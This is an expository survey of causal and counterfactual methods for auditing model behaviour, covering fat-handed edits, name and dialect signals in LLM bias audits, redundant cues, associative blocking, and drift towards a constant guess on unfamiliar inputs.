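Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, found that an intervention can shrink the gap between groups without reducing how often individual ratings change when the patient's gender is swapped. They asked Gemini-3-Flash to rate the urgency of emergency patients on a five-level scale. Telling the model to ignore demographics cut the gap between the shares of women and men rated at the two most urgent levels from 2.1 to 0.6 percentage points. But swapping the patient's gender and name still changed 11.7% of the ratings, the same as before. These changes are weaker evidence about gender than they seem, because in a separate run, replacing a name with another of the same gender and race changed 18.5% of ratings.

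Fairness researchers have debated whether group statistics are enough to establish counterfactual fairness. This property, the subject of *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), is equivalent to counterfactual invariance when Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race. Demographic parity is the condition f(X) ⊥ Z. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the two are "basically" equivalent. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the 2017 paper, disagreed in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. In his counterexample, a model scores people by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the model satisfies demographic parity. But someone well above average in one group might have been only average in the other, so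 the model may not be counterfactually fair. This can't be checked directly, because no data set contains both versions of the same person.

Silva's objection also applies to paired edits. They measure a latent-level effect only if the edited input is the one the person would have had if the factor had been different.

### Uninformative words that still matter

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to separate two properties of a word: whether it predicts the label, and whether changing it would change the label. Each sentence describes a food, and the label is the sentiment. The grammar chooses the food and the sentiment together, with these probabilities:

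| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Pizza** | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| **Sushi** | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α is 0.6, then 80% of the pizza sentences and 20% of the sushi sentences are positive. The food predicts the sentiment, but changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a sentence does not change its sentiment. A model that ignored the food and judged every sentence correctly would still output "positive" more often for pizza sentences.

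The grammar then generates the other words. A positive sentence has a plain verb and a positive adjective ("was delicious") with probability β₊, and otherwise a negated verb and a negative adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative sentence has a plain verb and a negative adjective ("was disappointing") with probability β₋, and otherwise a negated verb and a positive adjective ("wasn't delicious"). If β₊ and β₋ are both ½, "delicious" is equally common in positive and negative sentences, and so is "wasn't". Neither word predicts the sentiment on its own, but changing either the verb or the adjective reverses the sentiment, as in the XOR example.

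Such perfect balance is very rare, and Eisenstein expects almost every word in real data to correlate to some degree with the label. He concludes that researchers need knowledge of the task, not just correlations, to decide which words a model should ignore.

### What passed edits leave open

Even if edits to 300 randomly chosen inputs produce no flips, the model's true flip rate could be about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The result also covers only the values tested, so changing comedies to romances doesn't test how the model treats documentaries. An edit may also leave other signs of the factor in place. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which includes experiments with swapped demographic details, warns that a model with a low flip rate may still respond to demographics through correlated features.

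Random variation can also hide an effect. Suppose a model recommends admitting a patient with probability p for one version of a case and q for the other. Two runs can give different recommendations even on the same version. The expected rate of such flips between versions exceeds the average rate within versions by only (p − q)². If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the rates are 50% and 49%. *Instability Floors* (2026), on audits of medical language models, therefore cautions that a between-version flip rate no higher than the within-version rate is not evidence of no effect. Running each version many times and comparing the two probabilities would show the difference of 0.1.

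Finally, the definition applies to inputs that never occur. In the toy data set of red squares and blue triangles, let Z be colour. For a red square, X(blue) is a blue square, which never appears in training. Only the shape rule is invariant to colour, but the independence conditions cannot distinguish it from the colour rule. All pictures with the same label have the same colour, so both rules trivially satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, and both violate f(X) ⊥ Z. A test on blue squares can distinguish the rules, but a network could fail that test and still use shape on every picture it normally receives.

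## Edits that change more than one feature

Counterfactual invariance concerns an ideal intervention that changes one factor and nothing else, but real edits often change more. A researcher who replaces "Emily" with "Latoya" on a welfare application may want to change only the applicant's apparent race, but readers may also assume the applicant had a poorer childhood. If their decision changes, either belief could be the reason.

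### Fat-handed interventions

An intervention is fat-handed if it affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the variable the researcher meant to change. The term suggests a hand too big to move one object without knocking its neighbours. In *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, an early use of the term, Scheines considers it fatal to causal inference if the intervention affects the outcome directly as well as through the intended variable. The researcher can account for the extra route if it runs through a measured variable.

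For example, suppose an edit makes a complaint one unit angrier and also adds s exclamation marks. If the effects simply add up, then

change in output = b + c × s

where b is the effect of the anger and c is the effect of each exclamation mark. If every edit adds three marks, the researcher learns only the value of b + 3c. If some edits add none and others add six, the researcher can work out b and c separately. But this only works for side effects that the researcher thought to measure. Some are easy to miss, as when style transfer carries pieces of an elephant's outline into a picture along with its skin.

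Experiments on the mind may nearly always have this problem. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that psychological interventions are likely to be fat-handed, meaning that they affect more than the intended variable, and soft, meaning that they influence that variable without overriding its usual causes. For instance, a cheerful film meant to improve someone's mood might also make them more alert, and the day's events would still affect their mood. Eronen thought that researchers had no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from such interventions. *The hidden complexity of the simple world of basic experimental psychology* similarly argues that because a person's whole psyche reacts to an event, experimenters have only limited ways to isolate one mechanism.

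Researchers who edit a model's input can list every word or pixel they changed, but the list doesn't show what the model infers from those changes.

### When one variable is really several

Sometimes the problem is that the variable being changed combines components with different effects. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong (2022) imagines a clinical trial in which diets keep total cholesterol high in one group and medium in the other, and the medium group is 20% less likely to develop heart disease. The two main components of total cholesterol are LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A diet can lower the total by lowering either one.

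Suppose risk is 2 × LDL − HDL (the weights are made up), with LDL at 3 and HDL at 2. Total cholesterol (LDL + HDL) is then 5, and the risk is 4. Lowering LDL to 2 reduces the total to 4 and the risk to 2. Lowering HDL to 1 instead also reduces the total to 4, but raises the risk to 5. Lowering total cholesterol by one unit therefore has no single effect on risk. Dong calls this an ambiguous manipulation, citing Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*.

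Researchers can resolve the ambiguity by replacing total cholesterol with its two components, LDL and HDL. A larger or better randomised trial would not help, because the ambiguity remains even with no confounding and no random error. Holding HDL fixed would not help either, because the researcher would then be studying LDL. Image edits can be ambiguous in the same way. A researcher can raise a photograph's average brightness by lightening the animal or the background, and a classifier may respond differently to each.

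A single psychological concept can also cover different things. *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) discusses "impaired concentration", a term patients use for having a blank mind, having intrusive thoughts or drifting off topic. These probably have different causes and effects, so a treatment that "improves concentration" could be changing any of them.

Epidemiologists describe the general problem in terms of versions of a treatment, which are different ways of giving a variable the same value. The consistency requirement says that the versions must not differ in their effect on the outcome:

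the distribution of Y after setting X to x by method k is the same for every k

The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued in 2008 that obesity fails this requirement. People can lose the same amount of weight through exercise or diet, but exercise should reduce mortality more because it has other benefits. Hernán and Taubman concluded that policy research might do better to study exercise and diet than obesity.

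Dong objects that this argument does not distinguish between two sources of inconsistency. The effect of total cholesterol is itself ill-defined, whereas the effect of obesity might be well-defined even though exercise and diet are fat-handed ways to change obesity. If researchers knew how much exercise reduces mortality by other routes, they could subtract that amount. The blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice similarly objects that consistency is a theorem under the structural definition of a counterfactual, and that it only appears to fail when people confuse "had this person weighed less" with a particular way of losing weight.

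Suppose a researcher rewrites a review in five ways to make it "more negative", and the rewrites change a model's output by very different amounts. Negativity may be several features, which the researcher should test separately, or the rewrites may have different side effects, which the researcher should measure and correct for.

### Information equivalence

Even a one-word edit can be fat-handed if readers draw several conclusions from the word. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) studies this problem in surveys that vary one detail of an imaginary situation. If a survey calls a country a democracy, respondents may also think it is more likely to be in Europe. If they are then less willing to attack the country, the reason could be its government or its location.

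Let W be the wording (1 for "a democracy", 0 for "not a democracy"), D a respondent's belief about whether the country is a democracy, B their beliefs about its background, and Y their support for an attack. The wording is information equivalent if

B(W = 1) = B(W = 0) for every respondent

Each respondent would have the same background beliefs after reading either wording. These include only beliefs about features that democracy does not itself affect, such as a country's continent, so beliefs about the consequences of democracy can differ between the wordings.

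Dafoe and colleagues connect this condition to instrumental variables, a method economists use when they cannot set a cause directly. Economists look for an instrument, something that shifts the cause, and infer the cause's effect from how the outcome changes. The method relies on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that the instrument affects the outcome only through that cause. Here the wording is the instrument and D is the cause, so the exclusion restriction fails if the wording also changes B and B affects Y.

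A linear example shows the size of the error. Suppose the wording raises D by α and B by γ, and Y = βD + δB. The standard estimate of β divides the wording's effect on Y by its effect on D:

estimate = (αβ + γδ) / α = β + γδ/α

Let β and δ both be −0.10 and γ be 0.4. If α is 0.8, the estimate is −0.15 instead of −0.10. If the wording is less convincing and α is only 0.2, the estimate is −0.30.

Dafoe and colleagues tested for the problem in 2015 by surveying 3,080 Americans about a country that was six months from having a nuclear bomb. They ran placebo tests, which look for effects that should be zero, by asking about ten background features such as the country's region, wealth and main religion. They asked about these features as they were ten years earlier, to discourage respondents from treating them as results of democracy. With the basic wording, the two groups' average answers differed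 on all ten. People who read "a democracy" thought the country was richer and more likely to be mainly white, Christian and a US ally. These differences match real correlations, as one would expect if people treat the label as evidence about the country.

The researchers tried three remedies. One, telling respondents that the situation was general and not about a specific country, made little difference.

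Another approach was to state some of the background, namely the country's military strength, trade and alliances. This reduced the differences in beliefs about alliances and trade, and about closely related features such as joint military exercises, but rarely removed them. Beliefs about region, wealth, religion, race and oil still differed greatly. Adding details can also increase a difference. Dafoe and colleagues point out that placing the country in the Middle East should increase the difference in beliefs about religion, since democracy and having a Muslim majority are more strongly correlated there than in the world as a whole.

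Adding details also makes the scenario less plausible. No Western European democracy uses Sharia law in criminal trials, for example, so respondents have nothing to compare the scenario with. The same trade-off applies when editing a model's input, where specifying more details makes an edit less fat-handed but can push the input further off-manifold.

The most successful remedy was to give the difference an accidental cause within the story, which Dafoe and colleagues call an embedded natural experiment. All respondents read about a fragile democracy whose president had been shot. In one version he survived and the country stayed democratic, while in the other he died and the army took over. This greatly reduced most of the differences in background beliefs, because the path of a bullet doesn't depend on a country's religion or oil. But the result applies only to countries where one death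 could end democracy, and respondents might sympathise with a president who survived. To check for sympathy, the researchers reversed the story, so that killing a dictator brought democracy, and got a similar estimate.

Such stories need careful writing. In another experiment, respondents read about a company that gave out free childcare places by lottery. Those who read that they had won still had somewhat different beliefs about the company from those who read that they had lost. One possible reason is that the story did not state the odds, so the winners may have assumed there were more places than the losers did.

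In the democracy survey, the basic, detailed and accidental stories all led to the same conclusion, that people are less willing to attack a democracy. So an edit that fails the placebo tests can still give the right direction for an effect, though the researchers could not have known this without comparing it with a better design.

### Language models that fill in the background

Researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents or shoppers run into the same problem. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini to act as a customer considering one of 40 supermarket products. They set each product's price at 11 levels, from zero to twice the normal price, and collected 50 answers at each level.

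The model was first asked to fill in missing details. When the current price was higher, it gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a rival product, and more days until the product expired. All three are reasonable guesses about real shops, but the experiment was supposed to change only the current price, which cannot affect what the customer paid last time.

They then asked whether the customer would buy the product, and put similar questions to about 1,000 people representative of the US population. People bought less as the price rose. The model's simulated demand rose at first and then fell, even when the data for a price of zero were excluded. The filled-in details suggest that demand may have been lower at very low prices because those prices implied a product close to its expiry date. However, the details came from separate prompts, so they do not prove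 that the model used the same assumptions when it decided whether to buy.

Adding demographic details about the customer made the simulated demand more realistic but did not fully solve the problem. Gui and Toubia warn that added details can also distort the decision. A shopper may never think about a rival product's price, but including it in the prompt is likely to affect the model's answer.

Their preferred remedy is to tell the model how the experiment is designed. This works for the same reason as the story of the president. If something unrelated to the product determined the price, the price is no longer evidence about expiry dates or rivals. The remedy improved the simulations for every model they tested, including reasoning models.

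The drawback is the loss of blinding, the practice of not telling participants what an experiment varies. Blinding makes people less likely to behave as they think the researcher wants, and it keeps the situation close to a real decision. Gui and Toubia argue that these benefits may no longer justify blinding when the participants are simulated. Their argument is weaker for tests of a model's own biases. A hospital wants to know how a model treats patients in normal use, but telling the model that the researcher chose the patient's sex at random would reveal that it is being tested for bias.

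### Names as signals of race

Many tests for racial bias change only a name. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a study in which employers responded more often to résumés with White-sounding names than to otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names. Researchers have since applied the method to language models. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports that several such audits found a disadvantage for names associated with racial minorities, but that a recent one covering hiring, lending and medical triage found no difference that survived statistical correction.

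Names convey more than race. Dafoe and colleagues gave people descriptions of welfare applicants with names such as Emily or Latoya. Adding a rating of the applicant's quality as a worker made beliefs about the two more similar, but people still differed by name in how poor they thought the applicant's childhood had been and how likely they thought she was to have another child. Lower support for Latoya might therefore reflect racial hostility, beliefs about her circumstances, or both.

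If a name signalled only race, other signals of the same race should have similar effects. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this on LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 with 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a first name, African American dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement.

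For each combination of signal type and race, they measured how much the signal shifted the model's average answer to each question, compared with no signal. They then correlated these shifts across questions. With the same type of signal, the shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98. For users of the same race, the shifts from different types of signal correlated at only about 0.66. The type of signal therefore influenced the pattern of answers more than the race it was meant to convey.

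The 0.98 correlation does not rule out racial bias. Correlation ignores constant differences, so if a model recommended $1,000 less to every Black user, the two lists would still correlate perfectly. The researchers therefore compared average answers for Black and White users in each of nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine, the model appeared to favour Black users under at least one signal and White users under at least one other, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The result from a single signal differed from the majority direction for its combination in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. These figures measure disagreement between signals rather than error, because the majority may be wrong.

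One reason for the disagreement is that models do not always infer the intended race. The table shows how often two of the models inferred that a user was Black when the prompt contained a signal meant to convey this.

| Signal | LLaMA-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name (range over three name lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
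| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

The signals also change other features of the prompt, such as its reading level, which dialect lowers and an earlier conversation raises. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models. Dialect may therefore have affected OLMo2 entirely through other changes to the text, although a model's answer to a direct question about race need not reveal what influenced its advice.

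Other audits have tried to separate the effects of features that were edited together. In their study of emergency triage, Young and Matthews first swapped patients' names and genders together. Among the pairs whose ratings changed, Gemini-3-Flash rated the female version as less urgent 1.34 times as often as the male version, and for DeepSeek-V3.1 the ratio was 2.15. When they swapped only the gender, the ratio was 1.00 for Gemini and 1.57 for DeepSeek. The gender word alone was therefore enough to produce a bias in DeepSeek, but in Gemini the bias appeared only in the combined swap. Testing only the combined swap would have shown a bias in both models and missed this difference.

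In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked what the names they used conveyed besides race. The names conveyed the intended race almost perfectly, but impressions of social and economic status varied with race. They therefore treat any difference in a model's decisions as a response to everything the name conveys. The differences they found were small, and in the hiring tests where an effect remained after statistical correction, names suggesting White men received the lowest scores.

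A single name can also have an effect that could be mistaken for an effect of the whole group, so the pain study by Young and Matthews used two names for each combination of race and sex. It also included explicit labels, since training may have made models more careful when a prompt states a patient's race. Across 24 configurations of 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction. Pain severity ratings were equivalent to within one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid prescription results were less certain, and the smaller of the study's two experiments could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. Any rewording may also shift an answer, and a comparison with a neutral paraphrase can help measure that effect.

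### Studying the bundle itself

One reply is that the bundle of features an edit changes may be the right thing to study. Real applicants' names carry all their associations with them. If a hiring model scores people called Latoya lower, they are disadvantaged whether the model responded to race, class or an unfamiliar spelling. The name is also a well-defined treatment, since a researcher can change it exactly.

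Race is harder to define as a treatment. Dong recommends against using it as a cause by default, because people disagree about what an intervention on race would change. It might be certain genes, a person's upbringing or their ancestors' race, and each would have different effects. Tonneau and colleagues reach a similar view about language models. They argue that apparent race effects are better understood as responses to particular signals, and that the resulting gap between groups depends on how often each group uses those signals. If the groups' requests are otherwise alike,

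average output for a group = Σ (share of the group that uses signal s) × (output for signal s)

Suppose a model scores requests in a certain dialect 60 and all others 70. If 30% of one racial group and 5% of another use the dialect, their average scores are 67 and 69.5. This 2.5-point gap exists even if the model never infers anyone's race. Calculating it requires data on how people actually write, which an audit with invented prompts does not provide.

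The reply has limits. To remove the gap, a developer has to know which part of the bundle causes it, since hiding names would not help if the cause is dialect. Results for one bundle may not apply to another, as the reversals between signals show. And some questions are about a single component, such as whether people deny Latoya support because of hostility to her race. One approach to that question, described by Dafoe and colleagues, is to state the other details and measure the remaining effect, but this again assumes that each added detail changes only the belief it is meant to change.

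Researchers can also define the effect narrowly from the start. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which a language model rewrites text to make it more or less angry while preserving everything else. The paper notes that readers may doubt whether the rewriting changes only the anger, and reports that manual checks found no significant bias. But its method estimates the effect of a given rewriting procedure, including any unintended changes. That estimate can be correct even if the rewritten texts are also shorter or ruder, but it would then be wrong to call it the effect of anger.

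## When several cues carry the same information

An edit that changes only the intended cue can still mislead, because the rest of the input may carry the same information. For example, suppose a spam filter flags any message that contains a suspicious link or comes from a blacklisted address. When a message has both, deleting either one alone doesn't change the filter's decision, but deleting both makes the filter let the message through. A researcher who deleted one cue at a time would wrongly conclude that the filter used neither.

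### Two cues that add up

Many classifiers return a probability, and how much a cue appears to matter then depends on the scale used to measure its effect. Suppose each cue in a spam filter adds 4 to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of spam.

| Cues present | Log-odds | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 0.9997 |
| One | 4 | 0.982 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |

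Deleting one cue lowers the probability by only 0.018, and deleting the other as well lowers it by a further 0.482. Each deletion lowers the log-odds by 4. Probabilities are better for finding out whether the filter's decisions would change, and log-odds are better for finding out how much the filter adds for each cue.

Studies of which passages a language model draws on often use a third scale, the log-probability of the model's response. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a method that deletes one passage and measures how much this log-probability falls. Like probability, log-probability flattens out near certainty. In the spam example, the first deletion lowers it by 0.018 and the second by 0.675.

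Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, expects causes inside neural networks to often add up like this rather than be truly redundant, so that each has a measurable effect. But researchers often keep only effects above a threshold, and can then miss a cue whose effect is small while the other cue is present.

### Which cue was the cause?

Philosophers call the "A or B" case overdetermination. For example, lightning and an arsonist both set fire to a forest, and either fire alone would have burned it down. Under the usual legal test, something is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it, so neither fire counts as a cause.

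*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) proposes that a cause is typically an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. For example, a short circuit can burn down a house only if there is flammable material nearby, and an overturned stove could have started the fire instead. Mackie also allows causes that are sufficient by themselves, as the link in the spam message is. But his account of "A caused P" usually requires every sufficient condition that does not include A to be absent, so when both cues are present, neither counts as a cause. Mackie accepts this result because people hesitate to say which of two simultaneous bullets killed a man.

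David Lewis's original theory, which requires a chain of events that each depend on the one before, also counts neither as a cause. In *Postscripts to "Causation"*, he considers an extension that would count both. It treats a process as causal if most processes just like it, in other surroundings, show the required dependence. Lewis did not think the choice mattered much. On either version, the larger event made up of both events is a cause.

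Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* applies the but-for test under contingencies, which means that other variables may be changed first. If the blacklisted address were absent, the link would decide the outcome, so the link is a cause. The address is a cause for the same reason. The definition therefore counts both cues as causes, whether either one is enough or both are needed. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. Under this rule, when either cue is enough, only the pair is a cause of the "spam" verdict, and each cue is part of that cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) calculates each part's responsibility as ½, compared with 1 for each cue when both are needed.

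Describing the effect in more detail can change these verdicts. Halpern shows that if the model of the forest includes the fire's intensity, lightning and arson each become causes even under his stricter rule. Similarly, removing either spam cue alone would change the log-odds from exactly 8, but might not change the classification "spam". Lewis warns against describing effects too finely, because a big dinner that slightly delays a poisoning would then count as a cause of the death.

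In preemption, one cause acts and stops the other from acting. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, whose loan application is refused because she is a woman, which prevents a credit check that she would also have failed. Changing only her gender triggers the check, so she is still refused. Improving only her credit record does not help either. A paired edit of gender would miss the discrimination in her case, but the same edit to applicants with good credit records would reveal it.

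### Tests that reveal redundancy

The definitions of "cause" differ, but a researcher can measure the model's output f for every combination of cues and so describe the model without choosing one. The table compares five measures. In the first two models, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| Measure | "A or B" | "A and B" | Cues that add up (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A: f(both) − f(B) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
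| Delete both: f(both) − f(neither) | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Present A alone: f(A) − f(neither) | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Interaction: f(both) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ | 4 |

**Joint deletion** shows that at least one cue in a group matters, but not which. It assumes the researcher has found every copy of the information. It also removes more of the input than deleting one cue does, which tends to make the result less like the model's training data.

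Presenting one cue alone shows whether that cue is enough, but misses cues that work only in combination. The test also needs a neutral background, and its inputs can be very strange, such as a patch of colour with no object. It can reveal that cues carry much of the same information. *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022) used separate networks for shape, texture and colour on 12 kinds of object chosen for their distinctive shapes. Accuracy was 90% from shape, 84% from texture and 71% from colour, but only 91% from all three together. These figures show how much information the features share, but they don't show which features an ordinary network uses.

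A full factorial design tests every combination of cues, so it can distinguish all three models in the table. It works only if the researcher can set each cue independently. Ten cues that are either present or absent require 1,024 versions of each input, and some of these will be unlike anything in the training data.

The Shapley value, from game theory, averages what a cue adds over every order in which the cues could be introduced. For two cues, A's value is the average of the "delete A" and "present A alone" rows. This method gives redundant cues some credit, but it does not distinguish "A or B" from "A and B". It also assumes that it makes sense to average outputs on familiar combinations of cues with outputs on unfamiliar ones.

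In a conflict test, the researcher makes B point to the opposite answer instead of deleting it, so B can no longer stand in for A. If A contributes 5 to the log-odds and B contributes 3, reversing B gives 5 − 3 = 2, and the model follows A with probability 0.88. This result could be mistaken for evidence that B hardly matters, although B adds 3 whenever the cues agree. The test assumes that the model weighs the cues the same way when they disagree as when they agree. If they always agreed in training, every conflict is off-manifold. Deleting a cue can produce a much less strange input, since many ordinary messages have a suspicious link but no blacklisted address.

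Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, found similar patterns inside GPT-2 small, an early language model. They disrupted connections between its components, or restored single connections in a disrupted run. Disruption finds connections that are all needed but can miss interchangeable ones, while restoration finds interchangeable connections but can miss those that are all needed. They used this difference to sort connections into "and", "or" and additive groups, then removed one or two connections at a time. Removing one connection from an "or" group had little effect. The sorting method partly guarantees this result, so better evidence of redundancy is that the "or" groups almost always joined components that did the same job.

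### Repeated facts in language models

Company reports often state a figure in a chart and again in the text. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, tested four models on questions about long documents. For questions each model had answered correctly, they masked either the location the benchmark listed as the source or every location they had found that stated the fact. The table shows how often the answer stayed correct.

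| Model | Repeated fact, listed source masked | Repeated fact, all known copies masked | Unrepeated fact, listed source masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

There were only 25 to 32 repeated-fact questions per model, but the difference was large for all four. Masking one location tests whether the model needs that location, and masking all of them tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Yuan and colleagues point out that neither test shows which copy the model read. A system that masks only the passage a model cites, and withholds the answer if masking does not change it, could reject a correct answer because the document states the fact twice.

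A model can also have the same information in memory, which a researcher cannot delete by editing the input. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well deletion reveals where a model's claims come from, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Deleting one passage scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models, and deleting the whole context scored between 0.619 and 0.751. A method that fits a simple model to 64 random deletions per claim scored 0.507 on the one model tested, no better than guessing. The paper's explanation is that a model can often produce the same value from another source or from memory.

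Some methods treat a deletion's lack of effect as evidence that the model already knew the information. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* classifies every passage as already known if no single deletion lowers the probability of the response. Two identical passages could trigger this rule even if the model had just learned the fact from them, because deleting one leaves the other in place.

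Researchers also disagree about how much credit duplicates should get. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, score each part of a prompt by the information it adds to the rest, so that repeating a statement doesn't make it look more important. In their example, two people give a traveller the same directions, and the first should get most of the credit. But their formula gives exact duplicates zero credit each, because either can replace the other. The model may therefore still use a part that scores zero. The Shapley value would split the credit equally between the duplicates.

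### Which of two equally good cues gets learned

Deleting a cue also changes nothing if the model never learned to use it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on pictures in which each of two features perfectly predicted the label. They tested how accurately a simple classifier could read each feature from the network's internal activity. Colour was easier to read than shape when those two were paired, and shape was easier to read than texture when those two were paired. The order was the same in untrained networks. Training sometimes made the less readable feature harder to read than it was in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

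In some cases, an easy but less reliable feature suppressed a harder, more reliable one. Being able to read a feature from a network does not prove that the network uses it, but Scimeca and colleagues also found a strong preference for colour when they tested outputs.

A more recent paper, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), studies three cues (frequency, position and value) in small language models that compare pairs of entities. At each stage of training, the researchers tried to predict the model's answers from every subset of the cues. If a subset predicts the answers less well than all three cues together, it leaves out information the model uses. This test is informative only if the cues vary separately.

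Psychologists have studied the same problem in animals. In **overshadowing**, an animal that learns about two cues together responds less to one of them than if it had learned about that cue alone. In **blocking**, earlier learning about one cue prevents learning about another. *Selectivity in associative learning* describes Leon Kamin's original blocking experiment, in which rats first learned that a noise predicted a shock, then received shocks after the noise and a light together. They learned little about the light, although a shock always followed it.

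A common explanation is that animals learn from errors in prediction:

change in a cue's strength = salience × (outcome − total strength of all cues present)

Salience is how noticeable the cue is. If the noise already has strength 1 and the outcome is 1, the error is zero and the light gains no strength. If both cues are new and the noise is twice as salient as the light, the noise ends up with strength ⅔ and the light with ⅓, an effect called overshadowing. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, follows a similar rule in the simplest linear models.

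People show blocking too. *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes* describes experiments in which people first see cue A produce an outcome, then see A and B together produce it. Separately, they see C and D together produce it. They often rate B as a much weaker cause than C or D, although B, C and D preceded the outcome equally often. Comparing B with C and D separates blocking from the effect of learning about two cues at once.

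*Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning* compared two groups of crickets. The control group saw the first cue and received the reward at separate times, and later learned to prefer an odour that accompanied the cue. Crickets for which the cue had already predicted the reward showed no significant increase in preference for the odour.

Blocking does not always occur. Maes and colleagues reported 15 failed attempts to reproduce it. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, replied that the failures may have resulted from the team's choice of stimuli and reliance on a single control procedure. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning*, a study of adults in a virtual maze, also found no blocking. According to the paper, three current theories predict weak or no blocking when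 the cues are similar or involve the same sense, as the study's visual landmarks did.

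## How models respond to unfamiliar inputs

Deleting a cue, or making it contradict another, often produces an input unlike anything in the training data. The output may then change partly because the input is unfamiliar, an effect termed the novelty response. Suppose a researcher replaces the fur in a photo of a cat with elephant skin, and the classifier's probability for "cat" falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Some of the fall may be due to elephant skin specifically, but some might have occurred with any texture absent from the cats in the training data.

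### Drift towards the best constant guess

Many researchers expect neural networks to respond to unfamiliar inputs erratically and with high confidence. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more regular pattern. As inputs moved away from the training data, outputs often drifted towards a single value, close to the best guess a model could make without looking at the input:

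best constant guess = the value c that minimises the average of error(c, y) over the training labels y

For an ordinary classifier, the best constant guess is the frequency of each label in the training data. If 10% of the training X-rays show pneumonia, that guess is a 10% probability of pneumonia. For a model trained with squared error to predict a number, the best constant guess is the average of the training labels.

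The researchers found this drift on eight data sets. They tested image classifiers on corrupted photographs, sketches and artworks, clip art of household objects, and subtypes of animals and objects that were missing from training. They also used skin images from other countries, blurred faces, and Amazon reviews by new users. They measured how far each test set had shifted by training a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 means this classifier could not tell them apart, and a score of 1 means it always could. The higher the score, the closer the tested models' outputs tended to be to the best constant guess. The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers kept only the reviews that the model had misclassified, and models may be less confident about such reviews even when they are familiar.

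The explanation lies in how a network's layers work. Each layer multiplies the features it receives, φ, by a matrix of weights, W, and adds a set of fixed numbers, b, called biases. It then applies a simple function, σ:

layer output = σ(Wφ + b)

After training, W responds strongly to only a few combinations of features, those common in the training data. An unfamiliar input produces features that partly fall outside these combinations, so Wφ is smaller than for a familiar input. This shrinkage builds up from layer to layer until the biases, which are the same for every input, largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what their networks would output if the features in a late layer were all zero, and the result was close to the best guess that ignores the input.

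A made-up final layer shows the effect. Suppose it calculates the log-odds of pneumonia as 4φ₁ + 0φ₂ − 2.2.

| Input | φ₁ | φ₂ | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar X-ray with pneumonia | 1.5 | 0 | 3.8 | 0.98 |
| Less familiar X-ray | 0.3 | 1.4 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
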